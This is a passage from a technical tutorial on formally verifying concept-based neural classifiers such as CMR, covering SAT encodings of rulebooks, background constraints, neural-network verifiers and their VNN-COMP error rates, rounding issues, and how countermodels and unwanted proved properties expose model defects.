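Two solver queries reveal whether B has made a proof worthless. The first checks whether any assignment satisfies B. If none does, the constraints contradict each other and every property follows from them. The second checks whether any assignment satisfies B ∧ ¬P. If none does, B alone entails P and the learned rules are irrelevant, as with the softmax and the digits. The wavy-hair proof passes the second test because "not both bald and blond" still allows 1,024 combinations with "bald", and nothing in B prevents the output "wavy hair" for them.

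The constraints in B can also jointly rule out a property's premise. Suppose an engineer writes that every face has exactly one hair colour and, separately, that bald faces have none. Each constraint looks reasonable, and the two are consistent, but only assignments without "bald" satisfy both. Every prohibition about bald faces therefore holds vacuously.

### Making a constraint true of the encoder

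Training the encoder to respect a constraint does not guarantee that it will. Wu and colleagues train their facial-hair model with a penalty that grows with the share of predictions in which mutually exclusive attributes occur together or an attribute occurs without another that it requires. This reduces violations, but nothing in the architecture rules them out. LogicNet instead trains the classifier against a second network that learns to recognise inconsistent labels, partly from correct labels that have been deliberately corrupted. In the LogicNet paper's tests on realistic images, this more than halved the average number of inconsistent predictions compared with other methods, but did not eliminate them.

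Penalties of this kind can lead a model to give fewer positive labels, because most of the constraints forbid two positive labels together. The LogicNet paper criticises earlier methods for this. Ordinary accuracy hides the problem, since a model that answers "no" to all 40 CelebA attributes still gets 76.87% of the test labels right.

The reliable approach is to build the constraint into the output layer. For mutually exclusive concepts, a softmax with a strict threshold of 0.5 is enough. CREAM, the model in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), takes this approach by applying one softmax to each group of exclusive concepts, such as the eleven tail colours of a bird. If CMR's face encoder had a softmax over "bald", "blond hair" and "brown hair", the all-twelve combination could never occur, and the wavy-hair proof would need no further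 assumption.

The exclusion did not reduce accuracy in the one comparison that isolates it. Kalampalikis and colleagues tested CREAM on small pictures of clothing with eight concepts, restricting each class to the concepts that should influence it. With and without the softmax, task accuracy was 57.3% and concept accuracy was 99.1%. Task accuracy is low because the eight concepts do not distinguish all the classes, and even the true concept labels allow only 60%. By default, though, CREAM's task predictor receives probabilities, and two mutually exclusive concepts can both have a probability of 0.45. The exclusion is a statement of propositional logic only after thresholding, which CREAM also supports.

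The designer of a CREAM model draws a graph in which, for example, "clothes" points to "tops". The graph only determines which parts of the network can influence which concept, so the model can still predict "tops" without "clothes". An engineer who copies the graph into B as a list of implications would be assuming something that the model does not guarantee.

A softmax is also too blunt when exclusions overlap. Baldness excludes both blond hair and bangs, but blond hair and bangs go together perfectly well. One softmax over all three would forbid blond bangs. Constraint layers handle such cases by correcting the encoder's probabilities before thresholding. The LogicNet paper mentions a correction step of this kind by Giunchiglia and colleagues for networks with several yes/no outputs. For simple constraints, two operations are enough:

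- For a → b, replace the probability of b with max(p_b, p_a). If a is above 0.5, then so is b.
- For ¬(a ∧ b), replace the probability of b with min(p_b, 1 − p_a). If a is above 0.5, then b is below it.

Suppose the encoder gives "bald" a probability of 0.8 and "blond hair" 0.7. The second operation lowers "blond hair" to min(0.7, 0.2) = 0.2, and only "bald" remains. The constraint is symmetric, so the engineer has to decide which concept takes priority. If the photograph shows a blond person, the correction makes the labels consistent by deleting the correct one.

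The order of the corrections also matters, because a later one can undo an earlier one. Suppose "goatee" requires "beard" and "clean-shaven" excludes "beard". If a face is labelled both "goatee" and "clean-shaven", no value of "beard" satisfies both constraints. The layer must first apply the constraint that "goatee" excludes "clean-shaven", which follows from the other two. When the corrections run in a fixed order, the engineer can use a truth table or a solver to check that the final labels always satisfy B.

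#### Rejecting inputs at run time

The surrounding program can check whether each photograph's labels satisfy B and return no answer if they don't, which avoids changing the encoder. The proof then applies to every photograph that gets an answer. This takes only a few lines of code and works for any constraint over the labels, including ones that a softmax cannot express.

The drawback is that the program rejects some photographs. For the wavy-hair property, it only has to reject photographs with all twelve labels, which is almost none. Stricter constraints can make it reject a large share. Wu and colleagues found that the accuracy of earlier facial-hair classifiers drops significantly when logical consistency is enforced, so a program that rejected inconsistent labels would often give no answer.

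A program that can intervene at run time could also enforce the property by changing "wavy hair" to "no" whenever the label "bald" is present. This would guarantee the property as surely as the proof does. However, with the proof, the engineer knows in advance that the learned rules never need this correction on accepted photographs, while silently overriding outputs can hide that the model is badly trained.

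#### Verifying the encoder

The most demanding option is to prove that no image can make the encoder violate B. This property concerns a single run of an ordinary neural network, so it can be stated in a general verifier, but CMR's face encoder is too large for one to check. The encoder consists of ResNet18, whose parameters Debot and colleagues did not train, followed by five hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

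An engineer could try to verify only those 500 neurons. ResNet18 passes them 512 numbers, and the verifier would search for a list of 512 numbers in a chosen range that switches on all twelve labels. If no such list existed, the constraint would hold for every photograph for which ResNet18 produces numbers in that range. If the verifier found one, there might be no photograph that produces it. Debot and colleagues did not attempt either check.

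Starting from pixels has a similar drawback, because "every input" then includes random noise. An encoder that never labels a photograph both bald and blond could easily give noise both labels. A useful proof about the encoder therefore has to specify which images are admissible.

### Describing the images that count

Since nobody can write down the set of realistic photographs by hand, two lines of work use another neural network to describe it.

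#### Images that a generator can draw

In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) use a generative model, a network G that turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). They train one generator per digit, so every image comes with an intended class. This avoids the problem with plain global robustness, because all images from the generator for 8 should be classified as 8, and the classifier can assign the same class along any path between them.

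They call a classifier f δ-correct if, for every digit c, a random image from the generator G_c gets the class c with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Their version of global robustness is stricter. It requires that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of z,

f(G_c(z′)) = c for every z′ with ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ε.

The perturbation applies to the random numbers instead of the pixels, so it changes the shape or slant of a digit and usually leaves a plausible image.

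Both definitions involve probabilities, which Fijalkow and Gupta estimate by sampling. With 10,000 samples, they expect a precision of about one percentage point. Sampling tests a classifier on an unlimited supply of artificial images but does not prove that there are no violations. The table shows that it still distinguishes classifiers with similar accuracy on the ordinary test set. The values are percentages of correctly classified images. "Augmented" means that the training images included rotated, sheared and shifted copies.

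| Classifier | Standard generator | Augmented generator | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, standard training | 98.9 | 92.8 | 99.8 |
| Large, standard training | 99.4 | 93.8 | 99.8 |
| Small, augmented training | 97.8 | 95.2 | 99.9 |
| Large, augmented training | 99.3 | 97.7 | 99.8 |

For the small classifier with standard training, the error rate rose from about 1% to 7% when the generator also drew slanted and shifted digits. Two generators trained the same way on separate sets of about 17,000 images per digit gave nearly the same results. So the scores depend much more on which kinds of images the developer includes than on the particular examples.

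Generated images are not always realistic. Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 of them to five people, who correctly identified 96; the other four were unrecognisable or looked like another digit. Yet several classifiers scored about 99% on images from the standard generator. The gap could be due to chance, since the human test used only 100 images. But the classifiers could also be recognising traces of the intended digit that people do not see, in which case a high score would partly measure agreement with the generator.

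They searched for violations and, in less than a minute, found pairs of similar random inputs whose images were classified differently. They did not measure robustness for whole classifiers, because each sample needs its own local proof and tens of thousands of such proofs were infeasible in 2019.

A verifier could also treat the generator and the classifier as one network and try to prove a property for all z in a given range. Such a proof would cover only the images that the generator can produce from those z, and a real photograph outside that set could still violate the property.

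#### Images that another network accepts

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, put the second network into the property itself. They call it a specification network. To require that a self-driving car slow down at stop signs, for example, one trains a separate stop-sign detector g and proves that

g(x) = "yes" → f(x) = "decelerate"

for every image x, where f is the network that controls the car. The verifier encodes both networks in one query and searches for an image that violates the implication.

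The same method can restrict a proof to realistic images. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and it usually does this badly for images unlike its training data. If a(x) is the reconstruction of x, the property becomes

d(x, a(x)) ≤ ε → P(x, f(x)),

where d is the largest difference at any pixel. Unlike sampling from a generator, this gives a proof for every image that the autoencoder reconstructs well enough.

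Xie and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to handle several networks at once and ran 2,200 checks on handwritten digits and on ten classes of German traffic signs. They tested three kinds of property:

| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If a separate detector recognises class c, the classifier outputs c | counterexamples, one timeout | proved for all networks |
| If the autoencoder accepts an image, the classifier's prediction has high confidence | counterexamples | counterexamples |
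| Two networks give nearly the same outputs on every image | counterexamples | counterexamples |

Xie and colleagues attribute the successful proofs to the low resolution of the traffic sign images, which they shrank to 16 by 16 pixels. The proofs may also have succeeded because some detectors never output "yes", which would make the implication vacuously true. They report no check for this. Two separately trained networks would normally disagree on at least some noise images, so the check would be worth running before relying on the proofs.

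Without the autoencoder, the counterexamples for digits were often random noise, and none looked close to the original data. With it, the examples that Xie and colleagues print resemble digits, so a developer can learn something from them. However, the autoencoder may reject a genuine but unusual photograph, which the proof then doesn't cover, or accept a meaningless image that happens to be easy to reconstruct.

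CMR's concept encoder resembles a specification network, because the rule about bald faces also relies on a network to detect baldness. Xie and colleagues recommend training a specification network on different data from the network under test, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two do not share systematic errors. CMR instead trains its encoder together with the selector, on the same photographs and with shared layers. A separate baldness detector would be a more independent reference, but the proof would then have to cover pixels again. The networks that Xie and colleagues verified had at most 105 hidden neurons, about a fifth as many as CMR's face encoder adds on top of ResNet18.

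## Running the check

The check determines whether any assignment can satisfy T ∧ B ∧ ¬P. It can take anywhere from a minute of reading to hours on a graphics card, depending on how much of the model the formula describes.

### Reading the rules

Because T leaves the choice of rule open, a property has to hold whichever rule the selector chooses. With background constraints, the tests for prohibitions and obligations are:

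- A → ¬y holds exactly when no rule can be true together with A and B.
- A → y holds exactly when every rule follows from A and B.

If A is a conjunction and there are no background constraints, one pass over the rules is enough. For the prohibition to hold, every rule must contain the opposite of some condition in A. For the obligation to hold, every condition of every rule must appear in A.

Debot and colleagues justify their result about bald faces this way. Rules 2 and 3 for wavy hair both contain ¬Chubby as well as ¬Bald, so the same reading proves that the model never outputs "wavy hair" for a face labelled "chubby", again except when all twelve labels occur together. Nobody asked for this property, and it is a defect because chubby people can have wavy hair. Twelve pairs of concepts also rule out "wavy hair". For example, "big nose" and "blurry" together rule it out because rule 2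 excludes one and rule 3 excludes the other.

T cannot prove any obligation to answer "wavy hair". Rule 1 requires "bald" and rule 2 requires its absence, so at least one of them is always false, and the selector may choose that one. Of the 4,096 combinations of labels, T forces a "no" for 3,911, leaves 185 open and forces a "yes" for none. The background constraint that completed the proof about bald faces does not help here, because it makes rule 1 false for every admissible face but still lets the selector choose rule 1, which gives a "no". Even without rule 1, an obligation would need a premise that excludes nine concepts, and such a premise covers only eight combinations.

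The gap exists because proving a prohibition takes only one conflicting condition in each rule, while proving an obligation requires every condition of every rule to hold. It also exists because CMR outputs "no" by selecting a rule that is false for the photograph. Debot and colleagues list reasoning about negative examples as future work.

The gap remains even when the learned rules are correct. In the digit experiment, the sum 3 has four correct rules, one for each pair of digits. If the model detects a 2 and a 1, one of these rules is true and the other three are false. T allows the selector to choose a false one, so T does not entail that the model outputs 3 for a 2 and a 1. T does entail that the model never outputs 3 for a pair that doesn't sum to 3. An engineer can therefore prove that any sum the model outputs is correct for the digits it detected, but can't prove that the model will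 output a sum.

Adding a rule to a rulebook can reduce the number of provable properties but never increase it, since every rule has to pass the test. Debot and colleagues found that CMR's accuracy is robust to the number of rules, which is a good reason to keep the rulebook small.

With background constraints, a rule may conflict with A indirectly. Suppose A is "bald", a rule requires "blond hair", and B excludes the combination. No admissible bald face can satisfy the rule, even though the rule never mentions baldness. If B consists only of exclusions ("not both") and implications, the test is still fast. The engineer assumes A and the rule's conditions, derives what follows from them under B, and checks whether any concept would have to be both true and false. If none would and B is consistent, the rule and A are compatible. Constraints such as "at least one of these five" can require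 trial and error, which is better left to a program.

### Trying every assignment

A simple version of the "naive model checker" that Debot and colleagues used works as follows:

1. Take the next combination of labels, and skip it if it violates B.
2. Evaluate each rule on these labels. The result is the answer y if the selector chooses that rule.
3. If P is false for any of these answers, return the labels and the rule as a countermodel.
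4. If no combinations remain, report that P holds.

The table assumes that the program handles a million combinations per second.

| Concepts | Model | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | CelebA, as verified | 4,096 | 4 milliseconds |
| 20 | sum of two digits | 1,048,576 | 1 second |
| 37 | CelebA, all attributes that are not outputs | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 38 hours |
| 112 | birds | 5.2 × 10³³ | 1.6 × 10²⁰ years |

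A computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more concepts. Leaving out every concept that appears in none of T, B and P helps more. If only 30 of the bird concepts appear, about a billion combinations remain, which take 18 minutes to check. Fixing the concepts in the premise of a prohibition reduces the number further, because the property holds automatically wherever the premise is false.

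Where enumeration is feasible, the program is short enough to check by eye, and it lists every countermodel if it continues after the first failure.

### Asking a SAT solver

Where enumeration is infeasible, a SAT solver can run the check instead. The solver's input must be T ∧ B ∧ ¬P written as a list of clauses. Multiplying out the formula would produce far too many clauses, more than 10²⁶ for a rulebook of 20 rules with 20 conditions each, as in the digit experiment.

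The remedy is to give each rule j an auxiliary variable t_j that is true exactly when the rule is true. This takes 21 clauses for a rule with 20 conditions. Two more clauses per rule make y equal t_j when rule j is selected. Including the requirement that exactly one rule is selected, the whole rulebook takes 61 variables and 651 clauses. By comparison, the binarized digit network that Narodytska and colleagues encoded takes five million clauses.

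The two-rule formula, with the rules c₁ and c₁ ∧ ¬c₂ (written t), is small enough to solve by hand. To prove y → c₁, the solver starts from the negation, y ∧ ¬c₁, and searches for clauses in which only one part can still be true.

| Clause | Consequence |
|---|---|
| y | y is true |
| ¬c₁ | c₁ is false |
| ¬s₁ ∨ ¬y ∨ c₁ | s₁ is false |
| s₁ ∨ s₂ | s₂ is true |
| ¬s₂ ∨ ¬y ∨ t | t is true |
| ¬t ∨ c₁ | c₁ is true, a contradiction |

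This technique is called unit propagation. Each line follows from the ones above it, so the solver never guesses values. The same holds for any prohibition with a conjunctive premise and no background constraints. The premise makes at least one condition of each rule false, so every t_j is false, every s_j must be false, and no rule can be selected. In these cases, the solver makes the same pass over the rules that a person would.

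In larger formulas, such as those of the hierarchical model H-CMR, where rules depend on the labels that other rules produce, the solver has to guess. When propagation stalls, it picks a variable, tries a value, and propagates again. If this leads to a contradiction, it identifies the guesses responsible and adds a clause that forbids their combination. For example, if selecting rule 4 for "black throat" and labelling the bird "brown forehead" cannot both be true, the learned clause excludes the quarter of all assignments in which both are true. This method, conflict-driven clause learning, is the main reason solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables, although the worst case is still exponential.

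#### Many questions, or a count

The engineer has to run a solver separately for each question. For hundreds of questions about the same rulebook, a decision diagram may take less work, because the engineer builds it only once.

A diagram also gives the number of combinations that violate a property. A model counter, which is a program that returns the number of satisfying assignments, can do the same. The count has to be of label combinations, not assignments of T. For wavy hair, T has 193 assignments with the answer "yes", but only 185 label combinations allow that answer, because eight combinations satisfy both rule 2 and rule 3 and so each appear in two assignments.

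#### Checking the solver's answer

If the solver returns a countermodel, anyone can confirm it by inserting the values into the formula. The answer "no assignment exists" is harder to confirm, and solvers are complicated programs that can contain bugs. Modern solvers therefore write down every clause they learn. For each clause in this record, a separate checker assumes that all of its parts are false and applies unit propagation. If this ends in a contradiction, the clause follows from the earlier ones. The record ends with a clause that has no parts and that nothing can satisfy. (The solver also records some steps that need a slightly more general test.)

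In the hand-worked example, propagation reaches a contradiction without any learned clauses, so the empty clause is the whole proof. A checker is much simpler than a solver, and researchers have formally verified several checkers.

The checker confirms only that the clauses contradict each other. If the translation turned a negative role into a positive one, the proof would be correct but would be about a different model. To catch such errors, an engineer can run the real task predictor on a few thousand random label combinations, force each rule in turn, and compare its outputs with the formula. For a small rulebook, she can also compare the solver's result with full enumeration.

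### Verifiers for real-valued networks

Everything so far leaves the selector unconstrained. To prove an obligation for CMR, an engineer usually has to show that the selector gives true rules most of the weight, so the query must include the selector's weights. The verifier would search for an input that receives the labels in A while the true rules get at most half of the total weight. The labels and weights come from real-valued networks, which a SAT solver cannot handle directly.

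General verifiers combine over-approximation with case distinctions. In the earlier example of two ReLU neurons, over-approximation alone could not prove that the output never exceeds 2.2. A verifier can split the problem into two cases, according to whether the neuron that receives x₁ − x₂ is active:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the neuron passes its input on, and the output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
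- If x₁ < x₂, the neuron outputs zero, and the output is x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2.

Proving the bound can require checking 2^k cases when k neurons can each be either active or inactive, so tools differ mainly in how they avoid checking most of them. An SMT solver combines SAT-style search over the cases with a second procedure that checks whether the inequalities in a case have a solution. VHAGaR uses mixed-integer programming, in which an optimiser does the search. Branch-and-bound tools compute output ranges for many cases in parallel on a graphics card and split only the cases that remain undecided.

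The last approach currently works best. The tool α,β-CROWN, which uses it, won the annual competition VNN-COMP in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools, and again in July 2026 against twelve others (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In 2026 it decided 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track: it proved 1,982 and found counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, decided 3,108.

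These totals depend heavily on which queries the organisers included. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on five sets.

| Networks | Inputs | Parameters | The property covers | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | ranges of flight states | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | the entire state space | 12 of 12 |
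| VGGNet-16, photographs | 150,528 | 138 million | changes to one photograph, some to a single pixel | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | slight changes to one photograph | 123 of 200 |
| Binarized traffic-sign networks | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.8 million | changes to one photograph | 36 of 45 |

Tools can handle a network with 138 million parameters if the query concerns a small neighbourhood of one photograph. The controller certificates are global, but their networks have at most six inputs. CMR's obligations would require checking a large network over a large set of inputs. For the binarized networks, all 36 decided queries produced counterexamples, so no tool proved any property.

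#### A common language for queries

The competition uses a query language called VNN-LIB, in which the engineer describes a counterexample and the verifier looks for one. The networks come as separate files in the exchange format ONNX. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the language had no precise grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output. To check a two-run property such as monotonicity, engineers first had to merge two copies of the network into one file, as in the construction by Boetius and Leue. Roy and colleagues object that the verifier then can't share computed bounds between the copies, and that the merged file is not the one that runs in practice.

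Version 2.0 lets a query declare a second network as equal to the first and relate the two networks' inputs and outputs. It also requires a number type for each input and output, such as 32-bit floating point, and defines mathematically what a query means. ONNX has no formal definition, so Roy and colleagues list what one would have to supply and build the language on that list. They checked the standard's consistency in the proof assistant Agda.

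In 2026, every set in the main track also came in the new version, and most tools could read most of the queries. A separate track included 50 monotonicity queries on the ACAS Xu networks. Five tools took part, and four found a counterexample to each of the 50 queries.

### How often verifiers are wrong

A wrong "proved" is the most dangerous error a verifier can make, and it is hard to detect because nobody knows the right answer to most queries. If tools in the competition disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds one. On the vision transformers, for example, ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while the overall winner reported 123. This could be an advance or a bug. The developers of the set had removed most queries with known counterexamples, and no tool found a counterexample to any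 that remained, so the scoring could not have exposed false proofs.

The table shows the errors that Ladner and colleagues recorded in the main track, including missing or invalid counterexamples. They recorded none for Vibecheck, PyRAT and three other tools.

| Tool | Place | Errors | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | hidden counterexamples |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on hidden counterexamples |
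| CORA | 6 | 1 | encoded formulas |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 14 | encoded formulas |
| ACT | 10 | 10 | distorted digits, ACAS Xu |
| nnenum | 11 | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers |
| SobolBox | 12 | 2 | image generators |
| Agate | 13 | 955 | almost every set |

Agate's developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out. A negative total on one set of queries counts as zero, which let NeuralSAT come fourth despite 94 errors, so a high rank is no evidence that a tool is sound.

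Two of the sets are designed to expose errors. For "encoded formulas", Manino generated 100 random propositional formulas with up to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable, and translated each into a ReLU network, so the right answers are known in advance. Four tools solved all 100, given about 100 seconds for each. NNV and its successor n2v recognised all 50 satisfiable formulas but did not prove any of the others unsatisfiable. A SAT solver can easily solve formulas of this size, so it makes little sense to give a propositional question to a general network verifier.

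The other set, SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team designed, contains queries with deliberately hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods tend to miss. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, Vibecheck 39, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT 7. CORA found none but reported no false results, as expected of a sound but incomplete tool. α,β-CROWN's only error was on this set.

#### Rounding errors

A proof about the mathematical network may also not hold for the program that runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that computes x / (|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, the function is monotonic, never decreasing as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003.

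One alternative is to verify the code itself. Manino and colleagues collected 912 small C programs with known answers, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and ran eight software verifiers on them. On average, the tools gave the right verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one network layer at a time.

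Rounding also complicates the checking of counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that violated the query's conditions by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input slightly outside the permitted range, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its conditions exactly. If the output misses its condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers do not use that counterexample against other tools.

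CMR's proofs about hard concepts largely avoid rounding problems. The score is 0 whenever a proved prohibition applies and 1 whenever a proved obligation applies, and rounding cannot move either score across the 0.5 threshold. Rounding in the encoder may change a label, but the proof also covers the new label.

Independently checkable proofs are much less established for real-valued networks than for SAT. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs in the competition as a longer-term goal. Until then, an engineer can run two verifiers, preferably ones that share little code, and investigate any disagreement. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN, for instance, both compute their bounds with the library auto_LiRPA, so a bug in it could make both return wrong results.

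## Reading the answer and repairing the model

A countermodel shows that the formula T allows a violation, but the network may never produce it. A proof can also establish a property that nobody wants. The rulebooks that Debot and colleagues published contain examples of both.

Each output of their CelebA model with twelve concepts has one rule that requires all twelve at once. The background constraint "not both bald and blond" makes this rule false for all 3,072 admissible combinations of labels, which leaves two usable rules per output. These rules only require labels to be absent:

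| Output | Rule | Labels that must be absent |
|---|---|---|
| Black hair | short | arched eyebrows, blond hair, blurry |
| Black hair | long | 5 o'clock shadow, bags under eyes, bald, big lips, big nose, bushy eyebrows, chubby |
| Male | short | bald, blond hair |
| Male | long | 5 o'clock shadow, bags under eyes, bald, blond hair, blurry, brown hair, chubby |
| Wavy hair | short | arched eyebrows, bald, blond hair, blurry, chubby |
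| Wavy hair | long | 5 o'clock shadow, bags under eyes, bald, big nose, bushy eyebrows, chubby |

### Countermodels

Suppose an engineer wants to prove Bald → ¬Black_Hair. The long rule for black hair excludes bald faces, but the short one has no condition on baldness. In the simplest countermodel, "bald" is the only label present and the selector chooses the short rule. Of the 1,024 admissible combinations with "bald", 256 satisfy the short rule, so T allows "black hair" for a quarter of them.

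The property itself may be wrong, since a man who is bald only on top can have black hair at the sides. In that case, the engineer should change the property instead of the model.

"Never output 'black hair' for a blond face" is a safer requirement, but it also fails, because the long rule has no condition on blond hair. Only 16 of the 1,024 admissible combinations with "blond hair" satisfy that rule, but this count does not show how many photographs are affected. One of the 16 is a blond face with none of the other eleven labels, which is probably much more common in CelebA than most of the 256 combinations for bald faces.

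#### Real or spurious

For an admissible bald face, only the short rule for black hair can be true. The running model therefore outputs "black hair" exactly when the labels satisfy that rule and the selector gives it more than half of the weight. An engineer can look for a bald face that gets this output in three ways.

The easiest check is to run the model on as many photographs as possible. They need no human annotations, because the property concerns the encoder's labels. One photograph with the label "bald" and the output "black hair" shows that a real image can violate the property, but finding none doesn't rule this out.

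She can also construct an input. A program starts from a photograph of a bald man and changes the pixels step by step to raise the probability of "bald" and the weight of the short rule above 0.5, while keeping "arched eyebrows", "blond hair" and "blurry" below 0.5. The model is differentiable, so the program can calculate which changes help. If it succeeds, an actual input produces the countermodel, although the image may look so unnatural that the requirement was never meant to cover it.

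Only the third way can show that the countermodels are spurious. The engineer gives a general verifier both the selector and the encoder, and asks whether any input produces these labels and this weight. In the CelebA model, the selector adds one hidden layer of 100 neurons to the encoder's 500. The verifier does not have to handle the softmax that produces the weights. If the selector has one score for each of the three rules, a rule can get more than half of the weight only if its score is the highest, so it is enough to prove that the short rule never has the highest score for these labels. A lead of more than ln 2 ≈ 0.69 over both other scores guarantees more than half of the weight. As with checks of the encoder alone, the query would have to start from the 512 numbers that ResNet18 produces, and a violation found there may correspond to no photograph.

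According to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), when a branch-and-bound verifier's bounds are too loose to prove a property, the verifier tests whether the reported counterexample really violates the property and continues splitting only if the counterexample is false.

Some countermodels are probably spurious because of how CMR rejects a class. In the digit experiment without concepts for 0 and 1, the rulebook for the sum 0 includes a rule that requires a lone 8 and another that requires a 7 and a 4. T therefore allows the model to output the sum 0 after detecting an 8. Debot and colleagues explain that CMR learned these arbitrary rules so that it could reject the sum. If both images show a 1, no concept fits either of them, and the selector can reject the sum 0 only by choosing a rule that is false when no concept is present,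 such as the one that requires an 8. The model got 94.7% of the sums right, so it cannot often choose that rule when an 8 is present.

### Proofs of unwanted properties

Both usable rules for "male" require "bald" to be absent. Under the background constraint, T therefore entails Bald → ¬Male, so the model never outputs "male" for a face it has labelled bald. Most bald people are men, and the model misclassifies every man the encoder correctly labels as bald. The proof is as valid as the one about bald faces and wavy hair, but it shows that the model consistently follows an incorrect rule.

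Ordinary accuracy figures can hide this defect, because few photographs in CelebA show bald people. If 2% of the photographs have the label "bald", getting "male" wrong for all of them lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points.

An engineer can find such defects by listing every short property that T entails, without waiting for someone to ask about each one. Twelve concepts and three outputs give 36 prohibitions of the form "if this label is present, never output that class". Four of them hold:

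| Label present | Output that the model never gives | Sensible? |
|---|---|---|
| bald | wavy hair | yes |
| chubby | wavy hair | no |
| bald | male | no |
| blond hair | male | no |

Producing the list takes a fraction of a second, but someone who knows the subject has to decide which entries are sensible, because a solver has no information about which attributes men can have.

### Rulebooks that prove nothing

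For restaurant reviews, CMR has twelve concepts, which record whether the food, ambience, service and noise are good, bad or unknown. It has separate outputs for "positive" and "negative". No review should get both, but T does not entail this. Each output has a rule with no conditions, which is true for every review. If the selector chooses both of these rules, the model classifies the review as both positive and negative.

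Debot and colleagues interpret the empty rule for "negative" as a sign that the other rules could not produce a "yes" for every training example that needed one. The rulebook also contains rules that are always false, such as one that requires the food to be good, bad and unknown at once. The selector can therefore answer "yes" to any review by choosing the empty rule, or "no" by choosing one that is always false. If B requires each of the four aspects to have exactly one value, 3⁴ = 81 combinations remain, and T allows both answers for each output in every combination.

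An always-true rule is enough to make "yes" possible everywhere. "No" is possible everywhere if the rules can never all be true together, even if each of them can be true separately. In general, T leaves an output completely unconstrained when every admissible combination makes at least one rule true and at least one rule false. Two solver queries test for this:

1. Is there an admissible combination that makes every rule false? If so, T entails a prohibition for that combination.
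2. Is there an admissible combination that makes every rule true? If so, T entails an obligation for that combination.

If both answers are no, B alone already entails every property of the concepts and this output that T and B entail together. The table shows the result of counting the combinations rather than only checking whether one exists.

| Output | Admissible combinations | T forces "no" | T allows both | T forces "yes" |
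|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 3,072 | 2,532 | 540 | 0 |
| Male | 3,072 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 0 |
| Wavy hair | 3,072 | 2,888 | 184 | 0 |
| Positive review | 81 | 0 | 81 | 0 |
| Negative review | 81 | 0 | 81 | 0 |

Even the CelebA figures overstate how informative T is in practice. A face with none of the twelve labels falls in the "allows both" column for all three outputs, and faces with few labels are common. A better measure is the share of actual photographs for which T determines the answer.

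#### The connection to universality

The proof that CMR can match any neural network on a yes/no task uses one always-true rule and two rules that can never both hold. Such a rulebook always fails both queries. This is unavoidable because a model that can reproduce every classifier must be able to give either answer for every combination of labels. If T entails a prohibition for some combination, no selector can make the model answer "yes" there, so the model cannot match a classifier that does. A universal rulebook therefore cannot entail anything about the output.

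CMR's accuracy with missing concepts partly depends on this freedom. In one CelebA experiment, the only concept was "5 o'clock shadow". CMR learned three rules for every output: an empty rule, one that requires the shadow and one that requires its absence. This rulebook let CMR stay accurate, but it entails nothing about any output, and Debot and colleagues say these rules are not meaningful.

An engineer can prove less when concepts are missing, but some properties can still be provable. In the digit experiment without concepts for 0 and 1, CMR's published rules for sums from 11 to 18 remain exactly right. For sums from 2 to 10, the rules allow only outputs that are correct if every image without a detected digit shows a 0 or a 1. The selector has to guess between 0 and 1, but it cannot output 4 after the encoder detects a 5. What remains provable closely matches what the remaining concepts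 can express.

### Influence through the selector

Debot and colleagues suggest that making a concept irrelevant in the rules could ensure counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision about a person would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. Removing a concept from CMR's rules is not enough, because the selector still receives the whole photograph.

A loan classifier might have two rules, "steady income" and "steady income and no debts". If the selector tends to choose the first for men and the second for women, a woman with a steady income and some debts can be refused a loan that a man with identical labels gets. Someone who reads only the rulebook would not notice this, because neither rule mentions sex.

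The CelebA experiment with one concept shows that the selector can extract such information from a photograph. The rulebook left one of the outputs, "male", unconstrained, so any success at predicting it beyond what the shadow label alone allowed must have come from the selector.

The same problem prevents proofs that a concept is irrelevant. None of the usable rules in the twelve-concept model mentions "bangs", yet T does not entail that bangs never affect the output "wavy hair". The 184 combinations for which T allows both answers form 92 pairs that differ only in bangs, so the selector could produce "yes" for one member of a pair and "no" for the other without violating T. An engineer can still prove that bangs have no effect if the same usable rule applies in both runs. To measure the rest of the effect, she can compare how often the selector chooses each rule for people who have the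 same labels but belong to different groups.

#### Measuring reliance on the selector

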